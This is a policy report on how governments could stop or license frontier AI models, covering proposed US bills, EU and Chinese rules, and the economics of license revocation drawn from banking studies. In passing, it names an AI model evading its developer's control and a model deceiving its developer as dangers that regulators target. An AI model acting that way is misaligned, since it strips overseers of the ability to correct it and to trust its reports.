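1. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
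2. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary can issue a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal from there.

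Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Congress would receive every order. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but it would also prevent the government from using other tools it might have found.

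The word "imminent" may be less strict than it looks. The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of a few things, such as helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control. The text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, a present risk qualifies even if the disaster itself is not near. A model that could help someone build a weapon next year presents that risk today. A court might well read the phrase more narrowly, and a company would certainly argue for the narrower reading.

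Anthropic's draft would have required Commerce to petition a federal judge before acting against a model, and to make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would have decided every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have had to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought it would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law.

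There is a decent argument for requiring a judge's approval before the government can stop a model, because an administration could use the power to shut down a company's main product against a company it dislikes. Hashim, who thinks the draft is much too weak, accepts that a capricious executive branch had targeted Anthropic and that the company was trying to protect itself. But the July FRONTIER text offers much of the same protection through short time limits, a burden of proof on the Secretary and court review, without making the government wait for a judge while a dangerous model is running. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later conceded that the part of the draft that overrides state law was "not precise enough". The draft did have some advantages over the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

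SAFE combines the two approaches. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs said a separate emergency power would be reserved for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. At the pace Anthropic has reported for its own research, a developer might change radically before the standards applied to it.

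### What it would cost to disobey

A stop order restrains a company only if ignoring it is worse than obeying. The July FRONTIER text would allow fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking an order, or up to $900 million over a 90-day order if the government counts one violation a day. If the model earned its developer $20 million a day in profit, obeying would cost the company $1.8 billion, twice the maximum fine.

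The fine alone would not be enough to deter a company with a model that profitable, although the government might count many violations a day, for instance one for each business customer still using the model. The July text also makes willful violations a crime, and few executives would risk a conviction to protect a quarter's profits. At the largest companies, much of the deterrence therefore comes from the threat of criminal penalties against individual people.

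The July text sets lower penalties, of up to $1 million per violation per day, for breaking its rules on safety frameworks, reports and evaluations. A company at the bottom of the "very large" tier has spent an average of about $9 million a day on AI development over three years. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day, with no maximum, for deploying without taking part in the tests. A court could therefore impose a much larger penalty, but a developer cannot know in advance whether it would.

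SAFE also makes a developer liable for unintended actions that its model takes against third parties, so the developer can owe damages, in addition to any fines, even if no regulator acts. But neither fines nor damages take away a permission, and a rich enough company can treat both as a cost of doing business.

### Powers that governments already have

In the European Union, a developer needs no approval before it releases a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American bills' threshold, poses a systemic risk, and the model's developer must notify the European Commission. The Next Web reported that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever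 is higher. Such an order would cover one model in one market, so the developer would keep its other European products and all its sales elsewhere.

China comes closer to requiring advance approval. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. Officials examine the filing and can keep the service from launching, so in practice it works as model approval. A 2024 technical standard indicates what the examination involves. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it is supposed to refuse.

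China's regime shows that a government can examine models before release on a large scale. But much of that examination concerns political content, and the Interim Measures exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public. The regime therefore provides less evidence about whether officials can detect the dangers that worry American lawmakers, such as a model that deceives its developer.

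In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Hashim and colleagues nonetheless wrote that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. They also reported that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

These arrangements can be legally voluntary and still hard to refuse, because an administration can make life difficult for a company in many other ways. Their weakness as a deterrent is that the terms are unwritten, so a developer can't tell what would lead officials to object, how much evidence they would need, how long an objection would last or where it could appeal. This uncertainty may make the developer more careful about safety, or it may only make it more careful not to offend the White House.

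California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this kind of rule. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A developer that breaks any of the three states' laws can pay the fine and keep selling its model.

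New York nearly went further. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred releases that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This was a prohibition rather than a license, since developers would have judged their own models and the state could have sued if they judged wrongly. The governor and lawmakers removed the provision in negotiations, and the final law takes effect in January 2027. California is further along in applying its law, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance nationally and abroad.

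### Which texts would let a government close the company

The July FRONTIER text, the EU's AI Act and the three state laws contain no power to revoke a developer's right to operate. The sponsors of SAFE and of the Kill Switch Act have announced no such power, and the published analyses of the MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft describe none. The MONITOR Act's licensing regime covers models, not developers.

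The Graham–Warren bill of 2023 is still the clearest American proposal for a revocable license, since the Blumenthal–Hawley framework did not mention revocation. Anderljung and colleagues' development license could serve the same purpose if a government issued it to a company instead of for a single training run.

China is the exception among the regimes already in force. Its Interim Measures refer officials to general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information for penalties. For serious violations, those laws allow the authorities to suspend a business, cancel its permits or revoke its business license. They apply to any firm that handles data, so a Chinese AI company can lose its license without a regulator having judged it unfit to build frontier models.

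In practice, stopping a model can be almost like closing the company. Many developers earn most of their money from one family of models, and the July FRONTIER text would allow orders against developing a model as well as deploying it. An order that covered a company's best model and the successor it was training would stop much of its business for 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the order. Competitors would keep improving in the meantime, and some customers would not come back. The developer could lose a good part of its franchise value even though it kept all its legal rights.

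## Why would the fear of losing a license keep a firm honest?

Every power described so far, from a 90-day order against one model to the closure of a whole company, deters a developer only if it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the rules. Economists modeled this choice in the 1970s and 1980s for officials who take bribes, makers of shoddy goods and business partners who break their word. Together, their results give a formula for the largest gain from breaking the rules that the threat of losing a license can outweigh.

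### A job worth keeping

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed that governments deter bribery among their inspectors and police officers by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere and dismissing those who took bribes. The extra pay gives officers more to lose if they are dismissed, since an officer on ordinary pay could earn as much in another job.

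Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out the model in its simplest form. An officer can take a bribe b. With probability p the government finds out, and the officer loses both the bribe and the job and goes to work elsewhere at the ordinary wage. Otherwise the officer keeps the bribe and the salary. Honesty pays as long as the salary exceeds the ordinary wage by at least

b(1 − p)/p

If a firm would forfeit a $10,000 bribe when caught and has a one-in-five chance of detection, its license must be worth $40,000 for the risk of losing it to offset the expected gain from the bribe. If the government caught half of all offenders, a license worth $10,000 would be enough.

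High pay can therefore substitute for frequent checks. Becker and Stigler also proposed recovering the cost by selling the job. A recruit would pay an entrance fee equal to the extra pay, so the job as a whole would be worth no more than any other, but from then on the recruit would have the extra pay to lose. In theory, the government could then save money by checking hardly anyone. But once it has collected the fee, it can profit by firing the officer on a pretext and selling the job again. Olken gives this as the reason not to let the chance of detection fall to zero.

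Some evidence suggests that real officials think this way. Olken describes a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of hospitals in Buenos Aires during a corruption crackdown that began in 1996. The prices hospitals paid for the same supplies fell by about 15% in the first nine months, when monitoring was strictest, and then settled about 10% below the old level. Purchasing officers' pay made no clear difference to prices in the strict period, but once monitoring eased, hospitals with better-paid officers got lower prices. This roughly fits the formula, because extra pay is unnecessary when detection is nearly certain. However, the study covered only 544 purchases in one city.

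A study by Niehaus and Sukhtankar of a public employment program in India, also discussed in Olken's lecture, found that officials stole less from one kind of project when stealing from another kind became more profitable. They seem to have taken more care to keep their jobs because the jobs offered more to steal. A firm may likewise protect its license because it profits from misconduct the regulator doesn't see, so good behavior where the regulator is looking doesn't prove good behavior elsewhere.

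### Customers worth keeping

A firm stands to lose business rather than a salary. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models firms selling goods whose quality buyers can judge only after paying. The model has no courts or regulators, and it assumes that if a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period and never trusts the firm again.

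The threat of losing customers does not by itself keep a firm honest. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the firm loses no profit when customers leave, so it does better to cheat once and leave the market. It will stay honest only if the price is far enough above cost that future profits outweigh the quick gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler likened this premium to "protection money" that consumers pay. This is the most important result in the early literature for licensing, because the threat of revocation means little to a firm that could earn just as much without a license.

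A higher price also rewards cheating, because a cheating firm collects it too and will try to sell as much as possible before buyers catch on. Klein and Leffler found that the reward for honesty usually grows faster. At an interest rate of 5%, some price will be high enough to keep a firm honest unless a cheating firm can expand its output by more than 20 times what it would have sold honestly. Few factories could do that. A company that rents out access to software might come closer, though its supply of computers would still limit it.

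Specialized assets add to what a firm can lose. A luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop is worth almost nothing anywhere else, and Klein and Leffler treated this kind of spending as collateral. A firm can therefore have a great deal at stake even if it earns only an ordinary return on everything it has invested. Its stake depends on how much more its owners earn by keeping the business than they could earn after losing it and selling whatever they could.

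Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treated the extra price as a return on the cost of building a good name. Newcomers have to sell good products at the price of bad ones until buyers trust them, and the extra they charge later pays them back. Shapiro (1980), in an earlier version titled *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gave a formula in which the extra price equals one period's interest on the money a firm would save by cutting quality to the minimum.

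Suppose a good product costs $100 to make, a bad one costs $60, and the interest rate is 10% per period. Cheating saves $40, so the markup is 10% of that, or $4, and the price is $104. A firm that cheats makes $44 once, while a firm that stays honest makes $4 now and $4 in every later period, which is also worth $44 today.

If buyers need five periods to notice bad quality instead of one, the extra has to rise from $4 to about $24, because the cheat collects the full price for longer. But if a legal minimum standard rules out anything that costs less than $80 to make, a cheat can save only $20 and the extra falls to $2. Rules that limit how much damage a firm can do therefore make the firm easier to deter, so a regulator with good safety standards can deter cheating with a less valuable license.

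Customers, however, will not punish every kind of misconduct. They stop buying when a product disappoints them, but they may happily buy a cheap AI model that helps somebody else build a weapon. A license can also deter harms to strangers, because an official can revoke it and end the business even when customers have no reason to stop buying.

### Hostages and the people who hold them

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) describes arrangements like these as hostages. A firm makes a promise believable by putting up something valuable that it will lose if it breaks the promise. The paper's main addition was that giving a hostage can benefit the giver. A supplier that must build special equipment for one buyer will charge less if the buyer has put up a deposit that it loses if it cancels the order. By the same reasoning, a company that asks for a revocable license, as Altman did in 2023,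 may be gaining trust in return.

But whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to keep it. Williamson (1985) notes in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* that a supplier holding a buyer's deposit may contrive a breach of contract in order to keep the money. He advises a king who must send away one of two equally loved daughters as a hostage to send the ugly one, because her captor would be less tempted to keep her. The example is dated, but the economics is sound. A hostage works best when it is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder.

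A government has less financial reason to revoke an honest firm's license than to fine it, because the treasury keeps the fine and gets nothing from a revocation. But an official can still misuse the threat of revocation. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, considered a scheme in which workers post a bond that goes to charity if they cheat, so that the employer has no reason to seize it. The employer could still threaten to give the bond away unless the worker accepted lower pay. An official could likewise threaten to revoke the license of a company that has broken no rule unless it provides political favors.

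### The condition

The argument about a license needs four quantities:

- π, the profit a firm earns each year with the license, above what it could earn without it
- δ, the value today of a dollar next year (if δ is 0.9, it is worth 90 cents)
- G, the one-off gain from misconduct
- q, the probability that the firm loses its license if it takes G

The derivation has three steps.

1. If the firm keeps its license, next year's profit is worth δπ today, the following year's is worth δ²π, and so on. These add up to δπ/(1 − δ), which is the license's franchise value.
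2. If the firm misbehaves, it gets G at once and still earns this year's profit, but with probability q it loses all the later years. Its expected loss is q times the franchise value.
3. The firm stays honest if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

G ≤ qδπ/(1 − δ)

If a firm has π = $10 million, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, its franchise value is $90 million and its expected loss from cheating is $45 million. It will turn down a dishonest gain of $40 million but accept one of $50 million. The $45 million limit is the same if the firm could repeat the offense every year, because each repetition puts the license at risk again.

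In this version the firm keeps G even when the regulator catches it, whereas Becker and Stigler's officer had to give up the bribe. If the authorities also immediately took back G from every firm they caught, the limit would double to $90 million. If the firm kept G but lost its license five years after the offense instead of one, the limit would fall to about $30 million.

Becker's work on crime concluded that the cheapest deterrent is a tiny chance of an enormous penalty. Dickens and colleagues pointed out that employers don't deter cheating this way. Companies check nearly every expense claim, rather than checking a handful and ruining anyone caught cheating. The explanations they found most plausible were legal limits on penalties and the harm that severe punishments do to morale.

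The threat of revocation is also limited because a license is worth only what the business can earn with it. If the chance of revocation were 1%, the firm in the example would need to make $500 million a year from its license, instead of $10 million, for the threat to deter a $45 million gain.

### What mistakes do to deterrence

So far an honest firm has kept its license forever. Real officials make mistakes, act on false complaints and sometimes punish companies for political reasons. Suppose an honest firm loses its license with probability e each year, and let V be the value of holding the license at the start of a year, including that year's profit. The firm earns π, and with probability 1 − e it still has the license a year later. So

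V = π + δ(1 − e)V, which gives V = π/(1 − δ(1 − e))

Misconduct raises the chance of losing the license from e to q, so the firm can blame only the difference on its own behavior. It stays honest if

G ≤ δ(q − e)V

With a 5% error rate (e = 0.05) and the other numbers unchanged, V falls from $100 million to about $69 million and the limit from $45 million to about $28 million, which reduces the deterrence by more than a third.

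| Yearly chance that an honest firm loses its license | Value of the license (V) | Largest gain that the threat outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | $45 million |
| 5% | $69 million | $28 million |
| 10% | $53 million | $19 million |
| 20% | $36 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $18 million | nothing |

A regulator's mistakes weaken deterrence in two ways. They make the license less valuable, because the firm expects to hold it for a shorter time, and they make honesty less effective at protecting it. At a 5% error rate, the license's lower value accounts for most of the lost deterrence. In the bottom row, honest and dishonest firms are equally likely to lose their licenses, so the threat of revocation deters nobody, even if the regulator closes half the industry every year.

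A regulator can therefore deter less by becoming harsher. Suppose it starts acting on weaker evidence, which catches more offenders but also closes 5% of honest firms each year. To get back to the original $45 million, it would have to raise the chance of catching an offender from 50% to about 78%. Appeals and high standards of proof protect the value that makes the threat of losing a license work. They also let some guilty firms go, but some of these safeguards add at least as much deterrence as they remove, so they are not merely concessions to industry.

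### Why not simply fine the firm?

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they put into a company but do not have to pay its debts, so a fine cannot take more than the company has. Suppose the firm in the example has $20 million that a court could seize. A fine of $200 million would deter it no more than a fine of $20 million. If the firm has an even chance of having to pay a year later, its expected loss is $9 million. Its expected loss from the threat of revocation is $45 million, because revocation also takes the firm's future profits.

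A fine, like the loss of a license, can take away a firm's future profits, up to the point where its owners would rather let it fail. Owners who expect $90 million in future profits, for example, would borrow to pay a $60 million fine rather than lose the company. But someone must be willing to lend to a company that has just broken the law, or the government must accept payment in installments. The law must also allow fines that large, and California's and New York's AI laws do not.

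Where large fines are practical, they have advantages over revocation. The company survives, its customers keep their service, and the fine can grow with the offense, whereas a license is either revoked or not. Dickens and colleagues recall an old objection to extreme penalties, that a thief who faces execution for stealing $10 might as well steal $10,000. Similarly, a company that expects to lose its license over a minor breach has no further reason to avoid a major one. A sensible law would use fines for most violations and keep revocation for those whose gains exceed anything a fine could recover.

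### What the argument assumes

The formula treats the firm as one decision-maker that cares about all of its future profits. Klein and Leffler assumed that managers maximize wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake, but also that they want what is best for the firm's owners. Suppose a dishonest deal is worth $30 million to the firm in the example and would earn its manager, who owns 1% of the shares, a $1 million bonus. The firm should refuse, since its expected loss is $45 million. But the manager's share of that loss is only $450,000, less than the bonus, so the manager takes the deal. An AI agent making the same choice would have no shares or salary.

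Somebody also has to detect the misconduct and prove it. In Olken's experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to certainty cut the share of missing spending from about 28% to 19%. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts, which proved no crime. Officials' relatives also became more likely to get work on the audited projects, and the auditors did not check who had been hired. For a license, q has to combine the chances of detection, proof and revocation. If a regulator notices 80% of serious violations, can prove half of those and revokes the license in a quarter of the proven cases, q is only 0.1 and the limit in the example drops from $45 million to $9 million.

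The threat of revocation must be credible, which means that the government would still want to carry it out after a violation. Revoking the license at that point will not undo the harm, but it will make the threat more believable to other firms. The government must weigh that single benefit against the disruption of closing a large company. If companies expect the government to back down, they will see almost no chance of losing their licenses, whatever the statute allows.

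It must also be hard for the license holder to start again. Klein and Leffler assumed that a cheating firm could not return to the same industry under a new name, and Shapiro's newcomers have to prove themselves before anyone will pay them well. Without such a barrier, a firm can cheat, close and reopen. If the owners in the example could get a new license through another company for $15 million, without interrupting their business, losing the old one would cost them $15 million instead of $90 million. The threat would then outweigh only gains of less than $7 million. A ban therefore has to cover the people and assets behind a company as well as the company itself.

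Finally, the threat works only if the firm expects future profits from its license. Klein and Leffler showed that a known end date can destroy trust between a firm and its customers. In the last period the firm has no future sales to protect, so it cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality in that period. The firm then has nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Trust can survive if buyers know that the firm will close someday but not when. The threat of losing a license can work even with a known end date, because the profits from a license need not depend on buyers' trust. A firm two years from closing still has next year's profits to protect. In its final year it has no future profits to protect, so a regulator will need some other penalty to deter it.

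## Do banks with more valuable charters take fewer risks?

Economists have tested this argument on banks more than on any other licensed business. A bank needs a government charter to operate, and its owners lose the charter if the bank fails. Large banks publish accounts and have a share price, so researchers can estimate what a charter is worth and how much risk the bank takes. In most tests, banks with more valuable charters took fewer risks. But in the United States the link faded after about 1995, and it is hard to tell how much of the link is due to the charter itself.

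### Why insured banks gamble

Depositors would normally avoid a risky bank or demand more interest from it. Deposit insurance removes most of that pressure, because the government repays depositors if the bank fails. A Cato Institute research brief on state insurance schemes of the early twentieth century compared insured banks with uninsured banks in other states and concluded that insurance caused banks to take more risk.

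Limited liability then gives the owners a reason to gamble. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and owes its depositors $95 million, so its owners have $5 million of their own money in it, which bankers call capital. The bank can play safe, or it can take a gamble that is equally likely to raise its assets to $120 million or cut them to $76 million. On average the gamble loses $2 million. But if it succeeds the owners have $25 million, and if it fails they have nothing and the insurer covers the missing $19 million. The gamble is therefore worth $12.5 million to the owners, while playing safe is worth only $5 million.

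Now suppose the bank's charter will bring in future profits worth $20 million today, which the owners lose if the bank fails. Playing safe is now worth $25 million and the gamble $22.5 million, so the owners play safe. With these numbers, any charter worth more than $15 million would stop them gambling.

Alan Marcus gave this argument a general form in 1984. In the version set out by Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, an examiner periodically compares the bank's assets with its debts. If the assets are worth less, the regulator closes the bank and the owners get nothing. Otherwise they keep the difference, plus a charter worth C. With yearly examinations, the value of their shares today is

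E = O + δpC

Here O is the value of the owners' claim on the assets alone, δ is again the value today of a dollar next year, and p is the probability of passing the examination (adjusted for risk, as in stock option pricing). Riskier assets raise O, because the owners keep the gains and the insurer bears the worst losses. But they usually lower p, which costs the owners more when the charter is more valuable.

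A charter matters less to a bank with plenty of capital. If the owners in the example had $25 million in the bank instead of $5 million, it would survive the bad outcome with $1 million left. They would bear the whole loss themselves, so they would refuse the gamble even if the charter were worthless.

The model also implies that a valuable charter makes gambling more attractive to a bank that is already insolvent. A bank with assets of $80 million and debts of $95 million will fail its next examination unless it gets very lucky, so taking more risk raises its chance of passing and keeping its charter. Any licensed firm could face the same temptation if it had already done something that would lose it the license once the regulator found out.

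### Where a charter's value comes from

A bank's future profits have several sources, and only some of them depend on the government:

- laws that keep rivals out, such as the old American limits on opening branches across a state or in another state
- ceilings on deposit interest, which stopped banks from outbidding each other for savings
- cheap deposits from customers who value safety, a nearby branch or a familiar brand
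- private knowledge about borrowers, who may find it hard to persuade a new lender that they are reliable
- lower costs than competitors
- the government's safety net, including deposit insurance and emergency loans from the Federal Reserve

Some economists use "charter value" only for the profits that come from restricted competition. A broader meaning that includes the value of good management and loyal customers is more useful here, because an owner whose bank closes loses that value too. Some of this value can survive under a new owner. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, note that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation typically looks for a buyer to take over a failed bank whole, but that a sale is unlikely to preserve all of the value if the bank depended on long relationships with borrowers.

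### Keeley's explanation for the failures of the 1980s

American deposit insurance seemed to work well for most of its first fifty years, even though it charged safe and risky banks the same rate, which tempted banks to take risks. In the 1980s, banks failed at an average rate of almost 100 a year, the highest in half a century. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why the trouble had not come sooner. Keeley hypothesized that competition had made charters less valuable, so bank owners had less to lose.

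Competition had increased. States were relaxing their limits on branches, cash machines let banks reach new towns without building full branches, and from the late 1970s money market funds offered savers a close substitute for a bank account. By the mid-1980s the ceilings on deposit interest were gone.

In a 1988 working paper, Keeley tested the hypothesis on 85 large bank holding companies (firms that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. Nobody can observe a charter's value directly, so Keeley estimated it from the ratio of the market value of a company's assets to their value in its accounts. If a company's assets are worth $500 million in its accounts but the stock market in effect values them at $520 million, the ratio is 1.04, and the extra $20 million is an estimate of the charter's value.

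Keeley measured risk in two ways. One was the interest rate a company paid on large certificates of deposit. Insurance did not fully cover these, so their holders had reason to demand higher rates from a riskier bank. The other was the company's capital as a share of its assets, at market values.

According to Furlong and Kwan's *Sources of Bank Charter Value* (2006), Keeley found that the average ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s. Charters tended to lose value when a state relaxed its limits on branches within its borders, but letting in banks from other states had no clear effect. Companies with less valuable charters also took more risk, as the hypothesis predicted.

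The result for capital is the less convincing of the two. A higher share price automatically raises both the estimated value of the charter and the market value of capital, so the two could move together even if no bank had changed its behavior. The interest rate on certificates doesn't have this problem.

### How large the effect is

Demsetz and colleagues studied more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994. Together, the companies held slightly less than half of all American banking assets. The researchers measured risk by the size of the swings in each company's weekly share price over a year. They measured charter value at the start of that year, to reduce the chance that risk was affecting charter value rather than the reverse.

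Risk was about 3.6% lower for each additional percentage point of charter value, measured as a share of the company's assets. A company whose charter was worth 5% of its assets was about 18% less risky than a similar company whose charter was worth nothing. At the average company, that difference would reduce the typical yearly swing in the share price from 33% to about 27%. This reduction is useful but modest, and few companies differed by as much as five points because most charters were worth close to the average of 2% of assets. Within the same company over time, the effect was slightly smaller, at about 2.9% per point.

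Companies with valuable charters had more capital and spread their loans more evenly across types of borrower. They did not lend less overall or avoid business loans, which are riskier than mortgages. Bankers with more to lose apparently stayed in the same business but ran it more carefully.

As charters became more valuable, risks that threaten the whole industry and risks specific to one bank fell by similar amounts. The researchers had thought industry-wide risks might fall less, because governments tend to help when many banks are in trouble at once. Banks may have had less hope of a joint rescue than the researchers supposed, or they may have found industry-wide risks easier to cut.

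### The Texas crash

Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, used data on 259 Texas thrifts to test both of Keeley's claims, that competition lowers charter value and that lower charter value leads to more risk. Thrifts, also called savings and loans, take deposits and mostly lend for home mortgages. Many had no share price, so Gan measured charter value by a thrift's profits relative to its assets in 1984, before the crash. This ratio was lower in towns with more thrifts, which supports the first claim.

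In 1986, oil prices collapsed and a new federal tax law made real estate less attractive. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30% below their 1984 level. The crash, which the thrifts had not caused, wiped out their current profits. In theory, a thrift with good prospects should then have become very careful in order to survive, while one with poor prospects should have gambled as much as it could.

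Gan looked for signs of gambling in thrifts' direct real estate investments and their brokered deposits. Direct investments were a small share of assets but could indicate a much larger exposure, because a thrift might put as little as $1,000 into a joint venture with a developer and then lend the project far more. Brokered deposits are savings that brokers collect across the country and place in large bundles. Thrifts had to pay high interest to attract them, and then needed risky investments to break even.

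| Share of thrifts' assets | Texas, 1984 | Texas, 1987 | Other states, 1984 | Other states, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct investment in real estate, average | 0.96% | 2.28% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Brokered deposits, average | 3.96% | 7.68% | 1.40% | 1.14% |
| Brokered deposits, gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles | 11.8% | 24.4% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Texas thrifts took more risk on average, and the gap between cautious and reckless thrifts roughly doubled, while thrifts in other states changed little. Urban thrifts with lower predicted charter value were more likely to increase their direct investment in real estate or to fail. The result for brokered deposits was similar but weaker. Gan found no such pattern among rural thrifts, which the crash had largely spared. This is what one would expect if the crash caused the extra risk-taking.

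Supervision in Texas was very weak. Three quarters of the federal regulator's district staff moved with its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, and examiners did not visit most thrifts between 1983 and 1985. Thrifts with good prospects still limited their risks. A valuable charter can evidently restrain a firm with little inspection when the danger is bankruptcy, which is difficult to hide forever.

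This is the best evidence for the theory, but it isn't conclusive. Gan predicted charter value partly from features of each town, such as its population density and the number of competing thrifts. Builders had overbuilt mainly in the cities, so a thrift in a dense, competitive town may also have had more chances to speculate, whatever its charter was worth. Gan concluded that less competition makes banking more stable, but that doesn't settle whether a government should protect profits for that reason.

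### The effect fades after 1995

Furlong and Kwan's 2005 paper covers more companies over a longer period (626 companies from 1986 to 2003). It uses four measures of risk: capital, overdue loans, share-price swings unrelated to the wider market, and the probability of failure. Over the whole period, companies with more valuable charters took less risk on almost every measure.

But when they examined each quarter separately, they found that the effect was strong until about 1995 and then largely disappeared, especially at the biggest companies, even though charters had become much more valuable. On a simple reading of the theory, the effect should have been strongest in those years.

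Furlong and Kwan's explanation is that banks had built up much more capital. By the time they wrote, 97% of American banks met the regulators' standard for being well capitalized. Like the bank in the example with $25 million of its owners' money, a well-capitalized bank has little reason to gamble, whatever its charter is worth. Supervisors had also become more attentive to risk, and uninsured lenders may have started charging risky banks more.

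Alternatively, much of the rise in charter values since the early 1990s may have been due to a good economy, as Furlong and Kwan suggest in their 2006 paper. If so, the market-to-book ratio had become a worse guide to what a bank would lose by closing. Both explanations could be partly right. If extra capital was the main one, the lesson for other industries is that a valuable license matters most when the owners have little of their own money at risk.

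### Who decides how much risk to take?

In *Corporate Control, Portfolio Choice, and the Decline of Banking*, Gorton and Rosen (1992) disputed the standard theory's assumption that shareholders decide what a bank lends. They argued that managers whom shareholders could not easily remove explained the industry's behavior in the 1980s better than deposit insurance did. As Gan describes their argument, a bad manager in an unhealthy industry may take excessive risks to look like a good one. Gorton and Rosen also found that the choices of well-capitalized banks did not fit the charter-value theory.

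Other evidence suggests that both accounts contain some truth. Demsetz and colleagues report that charter value still mattered after they controlled for managers' ownership of the bank. In a follow-up, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997) found that charter value and ownership both affected risk and that each changed the other's effect. Gan reviews work by two other groups, who found that the link between charter value and risk depended on which years they studied.

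The deterrence formula ignores the gap between managers' interests and the firm's. If Gorton and Rosen are right, that gap was wide enough to shape the whole banking industry.

### The crises of 2008 and 2023

Gorton later applied an argument close to Keeley's to the much longer calm before the panic of 2007–2008. According to a Cato Institute book review, he credits that calm to deposit insurance and interest-rate controls, which gave chartered banks a protected income and little reason to try anything new, until competition and innovation wore the protection away. This account fits the charter-value theory, but it adds much less evidence than the Texas study because it covers one long period in one country, when many other things also changed.

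The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how quickly a charter can lose its value. The bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low and lost heavily on them when rates rose. In principle, higher rates also help banks, because banks usually pay depositors less than the market rate, and the difference grows as rates rise. The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024) cites an estimate that this advantage was worth about $1.7 trillion to American banks in 2023, nearly as much as their $1.75 trillion of unrealized losses on loans and securities.

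But cheap deposits are valuable to a bank only while depositors stay. Much of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above the insured limit, and the bank collapsed when depositors rushed to withdraw it. Bank shares had beaten the wider market in 2022 but fell sharply after the failure. If a regulator relies on the value of a charter to keep a bank careful, most of that value could therefore disappear within a week, just when the bank is most tempted to gamble.

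### What carries over to other licensed firms

Market-to-book ratios can make the effect of charter value on risk-taking look smaller or larger than it is. A risky bank gains more from underpriced deposit insurance, which raises its share price and makes its charter look more valuable. That would hide some of the true effect. A run of bad loans lowers the share price and makes it more volatile, so a bank that has only been unlucky can appear to have both a poor charter and a taste for risk. Good managers may also earn higher profits and avoid foolish loans, even if they don't fear losing the charter. Gan's study avoids the problems with share prices, but nobody has been able to assign valuable charters at random.

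Even so, several researchers using different measures found the effect, and it appeared in Texas when theory predicted it would. The owners of a thinly capitalized bank probably take fewer risks when they have more future profit to lose. The evidence that the license itself has this effect is weaker, because most of the studies don't separate the license's value from everything else that makes a bank profitable.

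None of these studies measured deliberate misconduct. Making risky loans is usually legal, and a bank that loses too much on them fails because it runs out of money. In the formula for deterrence, q is then roughly the chance of such losses, which the bank can estimate for itself. For a bank that launders money, q depends on the authorities. A banker who responds strongly to the danger of insolvency might therefore hardly respond to the danger of getting caught.

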